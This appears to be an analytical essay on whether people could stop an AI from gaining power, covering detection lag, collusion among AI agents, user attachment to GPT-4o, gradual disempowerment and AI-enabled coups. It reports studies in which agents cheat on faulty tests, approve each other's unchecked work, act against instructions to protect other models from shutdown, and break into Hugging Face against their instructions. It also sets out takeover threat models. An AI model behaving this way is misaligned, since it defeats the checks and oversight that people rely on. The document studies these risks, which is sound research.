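Defenders can use fast AI systems too. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 averaged one recorded action every 22 seconds over four and a half days, judging by the timeline Hugging Face later published. Nobody could have reviewed all of those actions by hand in a reasonable time, but the company's AI-assisted analysis kept pace and separated real damage from decoys.

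But that analysis came after the break-in. During the attack, the monitoring system gave the alerts too low a priority, so nobody connected them, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week. It also advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an attack, because the commercial models it tried first refused to help. That option may not last, since Axios reported at the time that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models.

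Fast analysis can also be wrong, as the AI agents' mistakes in the outside investigation showed. A government that blamed the wrong country within an hour could do more harm than one that took a week to identify the company responsible.

Defenders may have weaker models as well. An internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI called it significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. If a model like that escaped, most of the people trying to stop it would be using less capable models.

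AI checks work best when they come before an action. Martin explains that in the experiment with 1,000 agents, a classifier examined every command and file edit before it ran, and another monitor reviewed the agents' actions afterwards. Blocking a harmful command before it runs leaves almost no response lag. However, someone has to install the classifier, and it can block only what it recognises as harmful, so it would not block a polite letter to a legislator.

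AI also does much less to speed up agreement. If it cut detection and attribution from four months to four days in the invented 14-month example, the lag would still be more than ten months, because people would still take eight months to decide what to do and two to do it. *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Basu, 2026) reports that more than 100 companies signed an open letter about AI-powered cyberattacks about five weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in. But signing a warning is much easier than agreeing on a restriction.

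### Agreeing before the emergency

People can shorten the agreement stage by doing most of it in advance. Stock exchanges do this with circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically when prices fall too far. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several percent within minutes, too quickly for any committee to meet. An automatic five-second pause in one important futures market was enough for prices there to stop falling and begin to recover.

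In the 14-month example, agreeing on the response beforehand saves eight months and leaves a lag of six. That is still too slow if the AI passes the point of no return after 13 weeks. Using AI to speed up detection and attribution would not be enough alone either, but doing both cuts the lag to a little over nine weeks, so opponents act in time. Governments could also shorten the action stage, for instance by requiring data centres to practise disconnecting a system.

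A prepared response can still fail if people don't carry it out. Six months before the Slammer worm appeared, Microsoft released a fix for the flaw the worm exploited, but tens of thousands of machines still didn't have the fix when the worm struck.

Emergency powers are themselves dangerous. South Korea's president declared martial law in 2024 under a constitutional power meant for real emergencies, and a government could use an AI emergency to silence a competitor or critic. Requiring a court or legislature to confirm an order within, say, two weeks would limit abuse without slowing the first response. False alarms would also do harm if the order stopped wage payments or hospital systems, so officials might hesitate to use the power.

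An automatic rule needs something it can measure. A stock exchange can track share prices and a bank can count payments, but no instrument measures how much influence an AI has over its users. An AI could also stay just below a known limit. For the payroll assistant, a workable measure might be the number of firms that can't pay their staff without it. A regulator could find this number by requiring firms to run payroll without the assistant once a year. The exercise would be a nuisance, but it would also keep the old methods working, so switching the assistant off would remain possible for longer.

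## Many AI systems, many attempts

Switching off one AI assistant leaves others running. Companies run thousands of agents at a time, and several companies sell competing models. Having so many systems could weaken the argument that opposition would stop an AI from gaining power, because people would have to stop every attempt, while the AIs might need only one success. But AI systems might also block one another, which could strengthen the argument.

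### How repetition changes the odds

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds and n the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 1% and n at 100, the probability is 63%, and it passes 50% at the 69th attempt. The formula also applies to time, so a 1% risk every year becomes a 63% risk over a century.

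Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose all hundred attempts use the same plan, which has a 1% chance of being sound. If the plan has a flaw, every attempt fails for the same reason, so the chance that at least one succeeds stays near 1%. Failures can also warn the defenders. If people respond to each failure by strengthening their defences enough to halve the next attempt's chance of success, the chances run 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, and the total never rises above about 2%.

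The table adds three more invented cases. Each has 100 attempts, and the first attempt has a 1% chance.

| How the attempts are related | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| Independent | 63% |
| All succeed or all fail | 1% |
| The defences have a 10% chance of being weak; if they are, each attempt has a 10% chance, and otherwise none | 10% |
| Each failure halves the next attempt's chance | 2% |
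| Each failure cuts the next attempt's chance by a tenth | 10% |
| Each failure raises the next attempt's chance by a fiftieth | 96% |

In the last row, only the attackers learn from failure. Even the hundredth attempt has only a 7% chance of success, but the small improvements add up. This kind of learning has a precedent. Wijk and colleagues found that during the Hugging Face attack, some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own tasks, so that the others would learn from the result.

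### What copies of one model have in common

Copies of the same model often make the same choices. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) gave 1,260 agents programming tasks that each included a faulty test, so an agent could pass every test only by cheating. None of the 360 agents running on two of Anthropic's Claude models cheated. All 180 running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did, as did nearly all running on Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. The other three models were less uniform, with about 80% of agents cheating when no teammate had influenced them.

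These results concern whether an agent tries to cheat, not whether a bid for power would work. They still suggest that a thousand copies should not count as a thousand independent attempts. If every copy tries the same plan against the same defence, the second row of the table is the closest match. But copies working for different firms face different defences, one of which may be weak. If a hundred copies amount to ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 10%.

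Copies also make repairs easier. A company that finds a fault in its model can retrain the model and replace every copy it runs, but not copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. Assuming that each failure halves the risk seems too optimistic, because people have to notice the failure, understand it and warn the other possible targets. For example, OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in June 2026 and let the test continue.

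Uniformity can also make things worse, because a plan that works for one copy may work for all of them at once. People would then have to undo a hundred successful attempts instead of one.

A single success matters most if nobody can reverse it. In the independent case, if people undo half of all successes before they become permanent, the chance of at least one permanent success falls from 63% to 39%. If they undo nine in ten, it falls to about 10%. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, thinks reversals may be difficult once people depend on an AI. The human record is more encouraging, since people stopped or undid more than half of the democratic declines that V-Dem counted. But removing a ruler seldom stopped wages from being paid, whereas removing an AI that people depend on might.

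### Whether competing AIs would block one another

Matthew Barnett doubts that any one AI could overpower all the others. Wealth among individuals, military and political strength among countries, and revenue among companies are all distributed very unequally, but one holder rarely has more than about 80% of the total. He thinks we should expect the same of AI systems unless we have better evidence.

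Eighty percent is more than a dominant power needs. Fiammenghi estimates that a state with about 45% of all capabilities can defeat an imperfect coalition of everyone else. Distributions with the general unequal shape that Barnett describes also vary a lot. If the second strongest of ten AIs has half as much power as the strongest, the third has a third as much, and so on, the strongest has 34% of the total, and the others could stop it by cooperating. If those fractions are instead a quarter, a ninth, and so on, the strongest has 65%, and the others could not stop it even by cooperating.

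One respondent asked why he had left out the distribution of power among species, where humans are far ahead of the rest. That comparison is less comforting, though humans reached their position while competing fiercely with one another.

Barnett's argument also needs the AIs to remain rivals. He considers several reasons why they might act as one and finds them weak.

- **They might be copies.** Barnett expects several companies to train their own models, and each company to adapt its models to different jobs, so that many AIs differ. Even identical copies might want different things if each cares about what happens to itself. Two copies that both want to control a budget have the same goal in one sense, but only one of them can get it.
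- **They might reason alike.** Some theorists think that agents who reason in the same way could cooperate because each can predict the other's choice. Barnett replies that cooperation is hard mostly for practical reasons, such as exchanging messages and dividing up work without waste.
- **They might merge.** A critic pointed out that developers already combine models by averaging their internal numbers. Barnett answered that he meant something else, two agents becoming one that pursues a compromise between their goals, and he doubts that the existing technique reliably achieves this.
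- **They might share a grievance.** If the law gave AIs no protection, they might unite against people. Barnett takes this worry more seriously and suggests giving them legal rights. Hendrycks recommends the opposite for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to decide which AIs spread.

The Hugging Face attack gives mixed evidence on the practical difficulties. The agents invented rules about who could change shared files and who could veto a plan, but some agents ignored the rules, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to object before going ahead. Still, hundreds of agents worked toward the same end. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of agents leaving the work to others, so the free-rider problem that weakens human coalitions was apparently much milder here, perhaps because nearly all the agents ran on one model and were trying to pass the same kind of test.

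Barnett adds that even a united group of AIs might choose not to fight. War destroys resources and the AIs could lose, so they might get richer by trading within the law. The weaker humans are, the less the AIs would gain by removing them. Respondents objected that even weak humans would be a threat, because they could still build new AIs with different goals. They also thought the damage from a war might look small to an AI that expected to control vastly more resources afterwards.

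A larger gap in the rivalry argument is that competing AIs could stop any one of them from dominating and still leave people with little power. In the hypothetical payroll case, the company let its assistant make payments because a competitor had already let its own assistant do so. Neither assistant could dominate the other, but both gained permissions. European empires also kept one another in check for centuries, but this did little to help the people they colonised.

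### An alliance against a domineering AI

Hendrycks nonetheless thinks AIs could be useful as guards. He proposes an "AI Leviathan", after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for a state strong enough to keep order. Many AIs, with human help, would join forces against any AI that tried to dominate or exploit the others. He takes the idea from Boehm's account of foragers who combined against would-be masters. He thinks such an alliance may be the best defence against an AI that is already malicious. He also wants people to build the technical means for AIs to cooperate openly before they need them, since safety features are hard to add later. Engineers are still patching the internet, for example, because its designers left out security at the start.

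He names several conditions under which the plan would fail:

- One AI is stronger than all the others combined. Hendrycks thinks power among AIs could become this concentrated, and he cites the same kind of unequal distribution that reassures Barnett.
- The alliance has no effective way to disable a hostile AI. Weapons let a weak person kill a strong one, but an AI with many backups may have no comparable weakness.
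- The AIs collude against people. An alliance that can restrain a dangerous AI could also restrain its human partners.

To prevent collusion, Hendrycks wants AIs to keep depending on humans, much as corals depend for food on the algae they shelter. But he concedes that people would have little to offer very capable AIs, and that AIs that got around this dependence would outcompete the rest. He still finds it plausible that a group of AIs with different goals would be less dangerous than a single powerful one.

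*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests a more modest version, modeled on the rewards that governments pay informers. An AI that noticed others behaving in a suspiciously coordinated way would report them and earn a bounty if a person or an automated checker confirmed the report. Some informers would work alongside the AIs they watched, while others would only observe. The bounty gives informers a motive to report, but the scheme relies on a checker that the colluding AIs do not influence.

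### Agents that approve each other's work

Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents check one another honestly. In a 2026 experiment by Shi and colleagues, two agents each completed a series of tasks and judged each other's work after every one. The rule was to approve work only after reading the complete record of how the other agent had done it. The experimenters made the agents' message limit too short for that record, so an agent following the rule always had to reject the work. In 93.6% of runs across ten models, the two agents came to approve each other's work anyway.

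*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen without any plan to deceive. The agents earned 10 points for each judgement that matched whether the work was correct. In Luo and colleagues' version, the work was correct about 87% of the time, so approving blindly earned an average of 8.7 points per judgement, while following the rule earned 1.3. An agent that kept rejecting work was repeatedly told it was wrong. After a few rounds, it wrote itself a note that the rule was too strict and began to approve.

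Fining agents for approving bad work is a poor remedy, because bad work is rare. Suppose that a correct judgement earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. Luo and colleagues show that, if work is correct with probability p, the extra fine for approving bad work must exceed

(4p − 2) / (1 − p)

before following the rule pays better. With p at 87%, the fine has to be above 11 points. With p at 99%, it has to be above 196. More reliable AIs would therefore be more tempted to skip the checks, and people would be less likely to notice until something went wrong.

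Luo and colleagues had more success when they trained a model by rewarding it for having the evidence, regardless of the quality of the work. On new sequences of tasks, the share of rounds in which both agents approved without the record fell from 65% to 1%, and the agents solved about as many of their own tasks as before. A trained agent also followed the rule when its partner did not. The training depended on software that could check exactly whether the record had arrived, which is much easier than judging whether an AI has too much influence.

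Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested whether such arrangements last. He ran 45 pairs of agents, 15 from each of three models, until both agents in each pair approved unchecked work, then restarted each pair from that point under different conditions.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents told that rewards have ended: rounds in which both still approve | 56% | 100% | 97% |
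| One agent replaced, no rewards: approvals by the agent that stayed | 73% | 99% | 56% |
| One agent replaced, no rewards: approvals by the newcomer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced, rewards continue: runs in which collusion returns within five rounds | 15 of 30 | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Both agents' memories erased, no rewards: rounds in which both approve | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs when the replacement was a different model. This is weak evidence that AIs from rival companies would form an alliance, because the agent that stayed behaved in much the same way with an unfamiliar partner. Cahyono concludes that it had learned to accept a summary as enough evidence, whichever agent it worked with. When he let the agents send complete records, they read them and rejected nearly all the faulty work he had planted.

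Erasing all of the memory worked every time, but deleting only part of it usually failed. Erasing everything would make the payroll assistant less useful, since its memory of each firm's accounts is one of the reasons people use it.

Agents' messages can also make collusion look more serious than it is. *Colosseum* (2026), a method for auditing groups of agents, separates collusion that changes what agents do from attempts that appear in their messages but have almost no effect. In Cahyono's experiments the agents' decisions changed, so the finding doesn't depend only on what they said.

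### Protecting and reporting other AIs

An AI police force would sometimes have to help people shut down another AI. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models on tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown. In *I’m Sorry Hal, I Can’t Say That*, Toback (2026) describes one of these scenarios, in which a fictional company called OpenBrain told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server. The researchers told the models about their past dealings with the other AI but didn't ask them to protect it. To protect the other AI, all eight models sometimes acted against their instructions, in the most extreme case 99% of the time. They did this more for an AI that had been cooperative, but also for some that had not.

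The researchers do not know why. Their suggestions, reported in Fortune (2026), include imitation of human behaviour in the training data, a general reluctance to harm others, and "something resembling AI solidarity". The explanation matters because a model that dislikes harming anyone should also hesitate to harm people, while one that favours AIs would be a poor guard against them. The scenarios were artificial and the 99% is a maximum, so it is weak evidence of how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

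The experiment by Ozer and colleagues tested something closer to Hendrycks's guards. The researchers added a fourth member, which they controlled, to each team of three agents. In some teams it announced that it had cheated and that everyone did. In others it said that it had left the faulty test unsolved and reported the problem, or it said nothing. Nobody told the agents to report a cheating teammate, but they could mention the cheating in their final report to the user. Agents using the two Claude models mentioned it 87% to 97% of the time, and those using the other five models 0% to 20% of the time. The low figures are partly due to agents not knowing about the cheating, since GPT-5.6 Sol agents never opened the message announcing it. Telling teams that a human auditor would read their chat made no clear difference.

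The teammate's example affected some models much more than others. Among agents running on DeepSeek V4 Pro, 78% cheated when the teammate was silent, 98% after it admitted cheating, and 45% after it reported the problem honestly. Across all seven models the differences were smaller, with rates of 63%, 66% and 56% respectively. One dishonest agent might therefore spread cheating through a group, but an honest agent might reduce cheating by more than a dishonest one increases it.

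The arithmetic of repeated attempts also applies to informers. A secret alliance of 100 AIs fails if any member tells people about it. If each has an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is again 63%. But adding members doesn't raise that chance if they are copies that all stay silent for the same reason. In about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so. Some thought it was not their job, and others saw no way to do it. A group that mixed models with different reporting habits, and gave them an easy way to reach a person, would be more likely to include an informer.

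These experiments don't show whether AIs could keep an alliance together for years. Cahyono's pairs played at most 13 rounds, Ozer and colleagues gave each agent at most 20 turns, and the Hugging Face attack lasted days. None of the agents had to divide a prize that one of them could have kept for itself. Human allies often fall out at that point, as the Soviet Union and the Western powers did after they defeated Germany. AI companies also replace their models every few months, so an AI in a long alliance would have to rely on successors that the company might have trained to pursue different goals.

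## Followers and dependants who resist restrictions

The argument that opposition would stop an AI assumes that the people who could restrain it will remain willing and able to do so, but the AI's followers and dependants can make them less willing and less able. For example, AI companies often replace their models, and some users fight to keep the old ones.

Users who become attached to an AI may treat a restriction on it as an injury to a friend. An organisation that has replaced its bookkeepers with an AI may have no fondness for it, but will still object if someone tries to switch it off. Investors lose income when a regulator limits the AI, and politicians who rely on those investors lose campaign money. All of them are in effect bandwagoning, though few would describe themselves as taking the AI's side.

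### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT from its release on 13 May 2024 until 7 August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Within hours, thousands of people were posting petitions and complaints, many under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told Sam Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days, or within 24 hours according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

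*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Many users objected that nobody had given them a choice. Lai thinks this turned private grievances into a collective protest about rights, although the data can show only that the two kinds of complaint tended to appear together. The posts came from 381 accounts, so they may not represent the many users who said nothing in public.

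The second round of protest was larger but achieved less, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT despite it. OpenAI (2026) had announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire the model on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that posting peaked around the retirement.

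The 6,270 accounts in Wu's collection wrote almost ten posts each. That is a small group for ChatGPT, but 0.1% of the hypothetical payroll assistant's two hundred million users would still be 200,000 people. The 0.1% figure also understates GPT-4o's appeal, since by then users had to pay for it and select it in place of the default.

The protesters won about six more months with GPT-4o. OpenAI also credits their feedback with shaping GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust how warm the model sounds. Software developers could still use GPT-4o after February, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, though Wu notes that the version closest to the one in ChatGPT disappeared four days after the retirement. OpenAI gave in to users when it had little to lose by doing so, but not after it had spent six months preparing a replacement.

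The protest delayed a change that OpenAI considered safer for some users. The company had listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. But OpenAI was replacing a product, and no regulator was trying to contain a dangerous AI.

Users' attachment to GPT-4o does not show that the model sought it, since people also grieve when a television series ends. A company that trains a model to please users may end up with one they love, even if the model has no goals about its own survival. OpenAI had already withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering. Users' attachment can still protect such a model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's feelings can lead them to oppose its removal.

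### Emotional reliance and personas that spread

In a 2025 trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for four weeks, randomly assigned to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Participants who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers did not set how long people used it, so lonely people may have used it more. A companion study of ordinary ChatGPT use found that emotional conversations were rare and concentrated among a small group of heavy users, which fits the pattern of the #keep4o protest.

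Users of companion apps have reacted similarly to changes. In 2023 Replika, an app that offers an artificial friend or partner, removed erotic role-play, and users described the change as a death. Its maker restored the feature for existing customers within two months. When another companion service, Soulmate, closed, some users tried to "reincarnate" their companion elsewhere, according to research that Lai reviews.

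Some users also pass AI personas on to other people. In September 2025 the writer Adele Lopez described users who believed they had awakened a personality in a chatbot, most often GPT-4o. Some campaigned for AI rights. Some also published prompts, which they called seeds, that others could paste into their own chatbots to produce a similar character. A persona that leads its users to copy it will spread even if nobody designed it to, as a chain letter does. Lopez collected striking public examples, so her work can't show how many people are involved or how long their interest lasts.

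If followers could easily move a persona to another company's model, withdrawing the original would achieve little. The GPT-4o protest suggests that moving one is hard. In 28% of the posts in Wu's collection that gave a reason for keeping the model, users argued that nothing else could replace it. Only about 2% of all the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives.

### Organisations that cannot go back

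An organisation can depend on one version of a model or on AI in general. Dependence on one version is fairly easy to solve. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* offers organisations that rely on an older model a limited time to adapt to a newer one.

Dependence on AI in general is harder to reverse, because the human alternative disappears. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can start before an AI is good enough to do a job. Once people expect AI to take over a task, firms stop training staff for it and students stop learning it. In the payroll example, few people would have trained as payroll clerks in the assistant's second year. By the third year, when the regulator proposed restoring the one-hour limit, firms would have struggled to hire anyone to do the work.

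The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways a dissatisfied customer can respond to a declining organisation, leaving ("exit") and complaining ("voice"). A firm that can't run payroll without an AI assistant can't leave, so it can only complain. It might complain to the AI company about prices or errors, but if a regulator threatens to interrupt the service, the firm will complain about the regulator.

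Firms that profit from an AI can also organise more easily than the public. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a limit on the AI would cost 50,000 firms $2,000 a year each ($100 million in total) and benefit 100 million other people by $3 a year each ($300 million in total). Society would gain overall, but each firm has a reason to pay for lobbying against the limit, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to defend a $3 benefit.

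### Campaign money in the 2026 elections

The 2026 US elections partly tested whether economic interests can defeat a backlash. Much of the AI industry's money went through super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. Its founder, the former congressman Brad Carson, expected public sentiment to beat money. He told NOTUS, a political news site, that his side had $50 million and 85% of public sentiment, while its opponents had $100 million and 15%.

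The side that wanted stricter rules spent $44.4 million, compared with $27.9 million for the side that wanted lighter ones, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). The first figure includes spending by Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, two groups that attacked candidates they considered too close to the industry. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that supports AI development, backed Republicans.

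| Group | Position on AI | Results in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation | Lost every competitive race it entered; won mostly in safe seats |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Supports AI development | Its Senate candidates lost in Maine, Michigan, Iowa and Kansas |
| Public First | Stronger safeguards | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Against the industry's political influence | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

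Leading the Future's most expensive competitive race in November was for a Senate seat in South Carolina, where it backed the Republican Darline Graham. Estimates of its spending range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Gage counts two other competitive races that the network lost, while Hashim counts only South Carolina (2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*).

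The network had more success in a Democratic primary in New York in June, where it spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the state's law on advanced AI. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so it is unclear what the network gained.

A super PAC's overall win rate is a poor measure of its influence, because it can choose races its candidates were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC whose methods the AI groups copied. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92%, but by White's count it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The coup data have a similar weakness, since plotters also choose when to act.

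These elections are weak evidence that voters will defeat the industry whenever it spends money. Leading the Future spent little on races where the outcome was in doubt. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Democrats also gained more than 40 House seats, and nine of the ten defeated targets in the table were Republicans, so most of them might have lost without any AI money. Local ballot measures on data centres are better evidence of hostility to the industry, because they have no party labels. Voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 of them.

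The industry was also divided. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes White's view that the contest between the two networks mirrored the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. If both companies had wanted the same law, the result might have been different. Companies can also lobby between elections, when voters pay less attention. People who live near a data centre lose little by voting against it, whereas the payroll assistant's users would lose a service they rely on every month.

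### Institutions that stop needing people

Attachment and money affect whether people want to oppose an AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could also lose the means to do so, even if no AI tries to take power. In their view, governments and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human workers. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of the economy, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI did most of the work, people would earn less, and their spending would have less influence on what firms produce.

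A state that gets its income by taxing workers needs them to be healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Strikes would also become less effective. If strikers can stop production in proportion to labour's share of the economy, a strike by a third of all workers would stop 20% of production when that share is 60%, but only 2% when it is 6%. Real strikes stop more than this because machines sit idle without operators, but this extra effect would disappear if AI ran the machines.

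Oil-rich states offer a partial comparison, because their governments can fund themselves from oil without taxing many people. Many are autocracies, and some political scientists think oil is one reason. Others followed individual countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. So a country can keep institutions that already work well even when its government has income that does not depend on citizens, but even Norway still needs its citizens as workers and soldiers.

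Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would notice the change and coordinate to stop it, because losses in one area weaken people's defences in another. Voters might try to protect jobs by law, for instance, but companies that had grown rich by replacing workers could spend their profits on changing the law and public opinion.

Jedlička replies that people can react to a change before it arrives. Customers who expect a bank to fail may withdraw their money and cause the failure, even if the bank was sound. His term "social singularity" refers to a break in society that expectations of advanced AI could cause. Workers who expect to lose their influence have a reason to strike or vote while these actions still work.

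Other critics question whether losing influence would leave people badly off. They suggest people could own shares in a fund that tracks the whole economy, or governments could tax AI and distribute the money. Defenders reply that it may be hard to own a share of everything valuable in an economy that AI is transforming. A tax also depends on a government that still wants to collect it for its citizens' benefit. When Kulveit (2025) posted the paper on an online forum, Matthew Barnett compared humanity to the aristocracy, whose loss of influence during the Industrial Revolution most people don't regret. But most people were not aristocrats, and many of them gained influence from that change, whereas in the AI case nearly everyone would lose it.

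Another objection is that if each person had an AI that truly served them, they could ask it which laws would leave people powerless, and then oppose those laws. One reply in the forum debate was that companies and other organisations will develop and use most AI, and that their interests match ordinary people's less well than they seem to. Another was that checking an AI thoroughly is expensive, so organisations that skip the checks may outcompete those that don't. Good advice would still help, but only if people could act on it.

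### Coups that need fewer people

In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson and colleagues applied a similar idea to deliberate seizures of power. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI could do their work, a small group or even one person might take over a country, including an established democracy. Davidson and colleagues were most worried about heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies, who could make AI systems loyal only to themselves, openly or in secret, or keep the most capable systems for their own use.

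Suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each has an independent 2% chance of refusing or informing on the others. The chance that all of them go along is about 13%. If AI replaces 90 of them, that chance rises to about 82% for the remaining ten.

This calculation assumes that one refusal is enough to stop a plot, which is often untrue. Many soldiers join a coup because it already seems to have succeeded. Refusal may therefore matter less in the first hours than over the following months, when the new rulers need people to collect taxes and police the streets. Soldiers would keep their power to refuse until robots replaced a large part of the army, which a government would struggle to hide. AI could replace some officials much sooner, such as those who process permits or payments.

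One commenter pointed out that a successful coup of this kind would be reassuring in one respect, because AI systems capable of taking over a country would have handed power to the person giving them orders. But the commenter also thought that attempting such a coup would make it easier for AI systems to seize power for themselves, because the plotter would have to trust the AI with the takeover and could not easily use people to control it.

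Davidson and colleagues want developers to build AI systems that refuse to help with coups. Such refusals would restore some of the protection that disobedient soldiers and officials provide now. But a country's safety would then depend on how well companies train their models, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face despite their instructions.

### When dependence leads to demands for control

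Dependence can also make people want more control over whatever they depend on. Psychologists call the urge to resist when someone takes away a freedom "reactance", and it helps explain the anger over GPT-4o. Of the posts in Wu's collection that gave a reason for keeping the model, 29% appealed to users' rights. These users depended on an AI and demanded a say in how its maker ran it.

However, they wanted the power to keep the model, not to restrict it. The payroll assistant's users might support a law that guaranteed them access to their records and advance warning of any changes, but oppose the one-hour limit. They would then have more control over the company, while the assistant kept all its permissions.

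In 2008 governments rescued large banks because their collapse would have disrupted payments and lending for everyone. The public's dependence on these banks also gave voters a reason to want stricter rules. In 2010 the US Congress passed a law that required the largest banks to hold more money against losses and to plan for their own orderly closure. A similar rule for AI companies could require the payroll firm to show how its customers would pay their staff if the assistant stopped working.

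The banking law followed a crisis in which millions of people lost their jobs or homes. In 2018, after years of lobbying, Congress relaxed some of the law's stricter rules for many medium-sized banks. One of these, Silicon Valley Bank, collapsed in 2023, and the government protected all its depositors, partly because thousands of firms had kept their payroll money there.
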